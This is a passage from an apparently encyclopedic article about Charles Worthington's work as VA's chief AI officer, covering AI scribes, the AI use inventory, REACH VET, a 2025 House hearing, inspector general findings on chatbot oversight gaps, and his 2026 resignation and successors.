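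Few results are public. When Representative Nikki Budzinski asked in September 2025 what would count as success, Worthington passed the question to Evan Carey, the acting director of VHA's AI institute. Carey said VA would measure user acceptance, veterans' trust, clinicians' workload and the tool's overall performance, but gave no targets. The subcommittee's chairman, Tom Barrett, said scribes save providers two or three hours a week, but VA's pilot had not started. His figure resembles the one from the VA GPT survey and may have come from it.

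VA had also asked 75 veterans about scribes, and 71 percent had no fears. Most of the others worried about privacy. Barrett asked whether VA deletes the recordings after transcription, and Worthington said that VA had procedures but that he did not have the details with him.

### The 70,000-case backlog

Worthington wrote that AI-powered document processing was helping VHA eliminate a backlog of 70,000 applications. This was probably the backlog at CHAMPVA, a health coverage program for some veterans' spouses and children. The ACLU also published May 2025 emails between him and a colleague, Maria Llorente, with the subject line "Using AI to Help with ChampVA Backlog". The emails show he was personally involved in arranging the help, but they do not mention the 70,000 applications.

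There are no public figures on how accurate the software was, or on how much of the reduction came from AI rather than from staff working through the backlog. Given that VA.gov had lost forms in earlier years, the number of applications VA had to correct or reopen would be a useful check.

### What the inventory counts

Worthington's team managed VA's AI use case inventory, a list of the department's AI uses published each year, and he called it one of the most transparent in health care. It had 227 entries for 2024, nearly 100 more than the year before, and 367 for 2025. VA classed 215 of the 367 as high-impact, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026).

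The count is a rough guide to growth. Carol Harris of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, testified that VA's AI uses rose from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024. But Worthington had said in February 2024 that VA was tracking over 100 uses, of which 40 were operational, so GAO may have compared only the operational uses in 2023 with all the uses listed in 2024. The 367 entries may also not all be working systems, since an entry can be anything from an experiment to a tool in daily use.

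### REACH VET and other clinical models

REACH VET uses a statistical model to find the veterans in VA care at the highest risk of suicide. A clinician then reviews each case and decides whether to contact the veteran. The program began in 2017, the year Worthington came to VA and well before he had any AI title. It belongs to VHA, and Carey answered detailed questions about it in 2025. Worthington reported on REACH VET to Congress, but there is no sign that he created or led it.

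VA had identified over 117,000 veterans this way by February 2024 and nearly 135,500 by September 2025. Worthington's claims for the program also became stronger. In 2024 he wrote that VA's evaluation had "associated" it with fewer suicide attempts, but in 2025 he said it was causing the reduction. The program may well reduce attempts, but flagged veterans get extra attention from people, and the benefit could come more from that outreach than from the model's accuracy.

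He made a similar slip about AI-assisted colonoscopy when he told the 2025 hearing that it had increased detection rates for adenomas (growths that can become cancer) by 21 percent. According to VA's strategy, the odds of detection rose by 21 percent, while the rate itself rose by about 4 percentage points, a smaller but still worthwhile improvement.

### Questions from Congress

Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called the September 2025 hearing "a distraction" from VA's deteriorating computer systems. OIT planned to cut at least 20 percent of its staff and had no permanent CIO. Harris agreed that the vacancy was a serious problem and added that OIT did not know what skills its workers had. GAO had 26 open recommendations on VA's management of technology.

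Worthington replied that VA had the resources for high-impact AI but that it was "a tough environment", with everything competing for money. In his written statement, he acknowledged that keeping AI experts was difficult and asked Congress to fund VA fully.

Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, doubted that VA could add AI to 172 facilities that barely shared information. Some sites had told him they could not run AI at all. Worthington answered that VA could not wait, because "AI is here, whether we are ready or not", and suppliers were building it into everything VA bought. He wanted standard tools that every site could use. His argument for preparing quickly is reasonable, but it does not help a hospital whose existing software does not work.

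Several questions were about data and consent:

- Barrett asked how VA stops vendors from using veterans' records for their own purposes. Worthington said contracts limit the use of health data to the agreed task, and AI systems must pass the same security review as any other software.
- Budzinski asked how veterans would learn that AI was involved in a benefits decision, where no doctor is there to tell them. He pointed to the public inventory. Few veterans are likely to read it, and it would not tell them about their own case. Another witness, Mohammad Ghassemi of Michigan State University, wanted something closer to a nutrition label that shows which parts of a patient's care came from which source.
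- Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick asked about bias. Worthington said high-impact tools had to undergo testing across demographic groups before launch, and monitoring afterwards. Harris said VA had reported needing more privacy officers.

Budzinski also named six people and asked about their links to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. Worthington, under oath, said he had come across several of them. He was "not exactly clear on the relationship" but believed they were VA employees, some of whom had at times been introduced as part of DOGE. He said he did not know whether they had seen medical records and that nobody had asked him to copy data.

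One of the six was Sahil Lavingia, whom Worthington had called "our DOGE engineering representative" in April. So Worthington knew more about Lavingia's role than his answer suggested, although the question was about all six and Lavingia could also have been a VA employee. Budzinski said VA had still not answered a June letter from her colleague Mark Takano about the group's access to data.

In hindsight, the most important exchange was about accuracy. Budzinski cited an inspector general's finding that an automated tool had failed to help staff assign correct dates to PACT Act claims. She said this failure had led to at least $7 billion in improper payments, and asked how VA would check its AI tools. Worthington said each use had a named owner VHA could follow up with, and that the health system was "particularly well designed" for this kind of monitoring.

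### The inspector general's findings

A month later, VA's inspector general opened a review of chatbots in medical care. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a January 15 memo, warned of a potential risk to patients. VHA let staff use VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat with patient information. A clinician could paste in part of a record, ask for a summary and use the result in the patient's notes. If the summary left out a drug allergy, VHA had no dedicated way to record the error and check whether similar ones were happening elsewhere.

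*VA's AI Tools Lack Patient Safety Oversight, Watchdog Warns* reported that VHA had no "formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks" from generative AI and had not coordinated with VA's patient safety center. Task & Purpose noted that the watchdog's memo was only two pages long and gave no cases of harm. Without a tracking system, however, VA might not have known about any.

The full report came out in June, after Worthington had left. VA OIG (2026) found that his team and VHA's AI institute had coordinated medical AI in 2025 "without a formalized governance relationship". The scribes had better safeguards than the chatbots, including a way to collect feedback and spot patterns. According to FedScoop, the inspector general also thought that VA may have created more vulnerabilities through its efforts to cut bureaucratic oversight in line with the 2025 White House rules. Worthington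 had welcomed those rules partly because they streamlined the requirements.

VA responded by adding the patient safety center to the VHA group that assesses AI, according to TechTarget. It also arranged for staff to report AI problems through an existing patient safety system, and the under secretary for health promised guidance on clinical use of the chatbots, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Report Highlights Governance Issues With AI Chat Tools*.

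Worthington shares responsibility for this gap with VHA, which decides how its clinicians work. The inspector general addressed the recommendations to VHA's leaders, but OIT had spread VA GPT across the department, and managing the risks of AI was half of Worthington's job. In its October 2025 strategy, VA had described its AI governance as "nascent but growing". It expanded access to the chatbots faster than it developed ways to catch their mistakes, much as it had added online forms to VA.gov before it could reliably track them.

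### Departure and successors

Worthington announced his resignation on LinkedIn on March 12, 2026. He gave little explanation beyond saying that "the time is right for me to step down". He called AI the most important technology shift since the internet and said he planned "to be building at this frontier at scale". The announcement came eight weeks after the inspector general's memo, but nothing public connects the two.

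VA split Worthington's duties between two people from March 16. George Waddington, a senior executive, became acting CTO. Kimberly McManus became acting chief AI officer and deputy CTO, responsible for the delivery teams' technical direction and daily operations. McManus had come to VA as a Presidential Innovation Fellow and served as Worthington's deputy for AI. She still had the acting title when she spoke at a health technology conference later in 2026, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*. VA has not announced a permanent successor for either post, and Worthington's next job is not public.

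VA kept using the AI scribes after Worthington left. In September 2026 it was planning a gradual expansion and seeking a department-wide contract, according to *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026). Becker's Hospital Review reported that clinicians can rate each note or write comments, which Abridge and VA's contract team review.

Benefits claims remain more contentious. At a July 2026 hearing, Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy CIO, said that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop. Budzinski replied that she was concerned about cuts to claims staff. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) notes that she also said some employees had reported incorrect information from the claims tools. The two concerns are connected because human review is a safeguard only if reviewers have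 time to find the errors.
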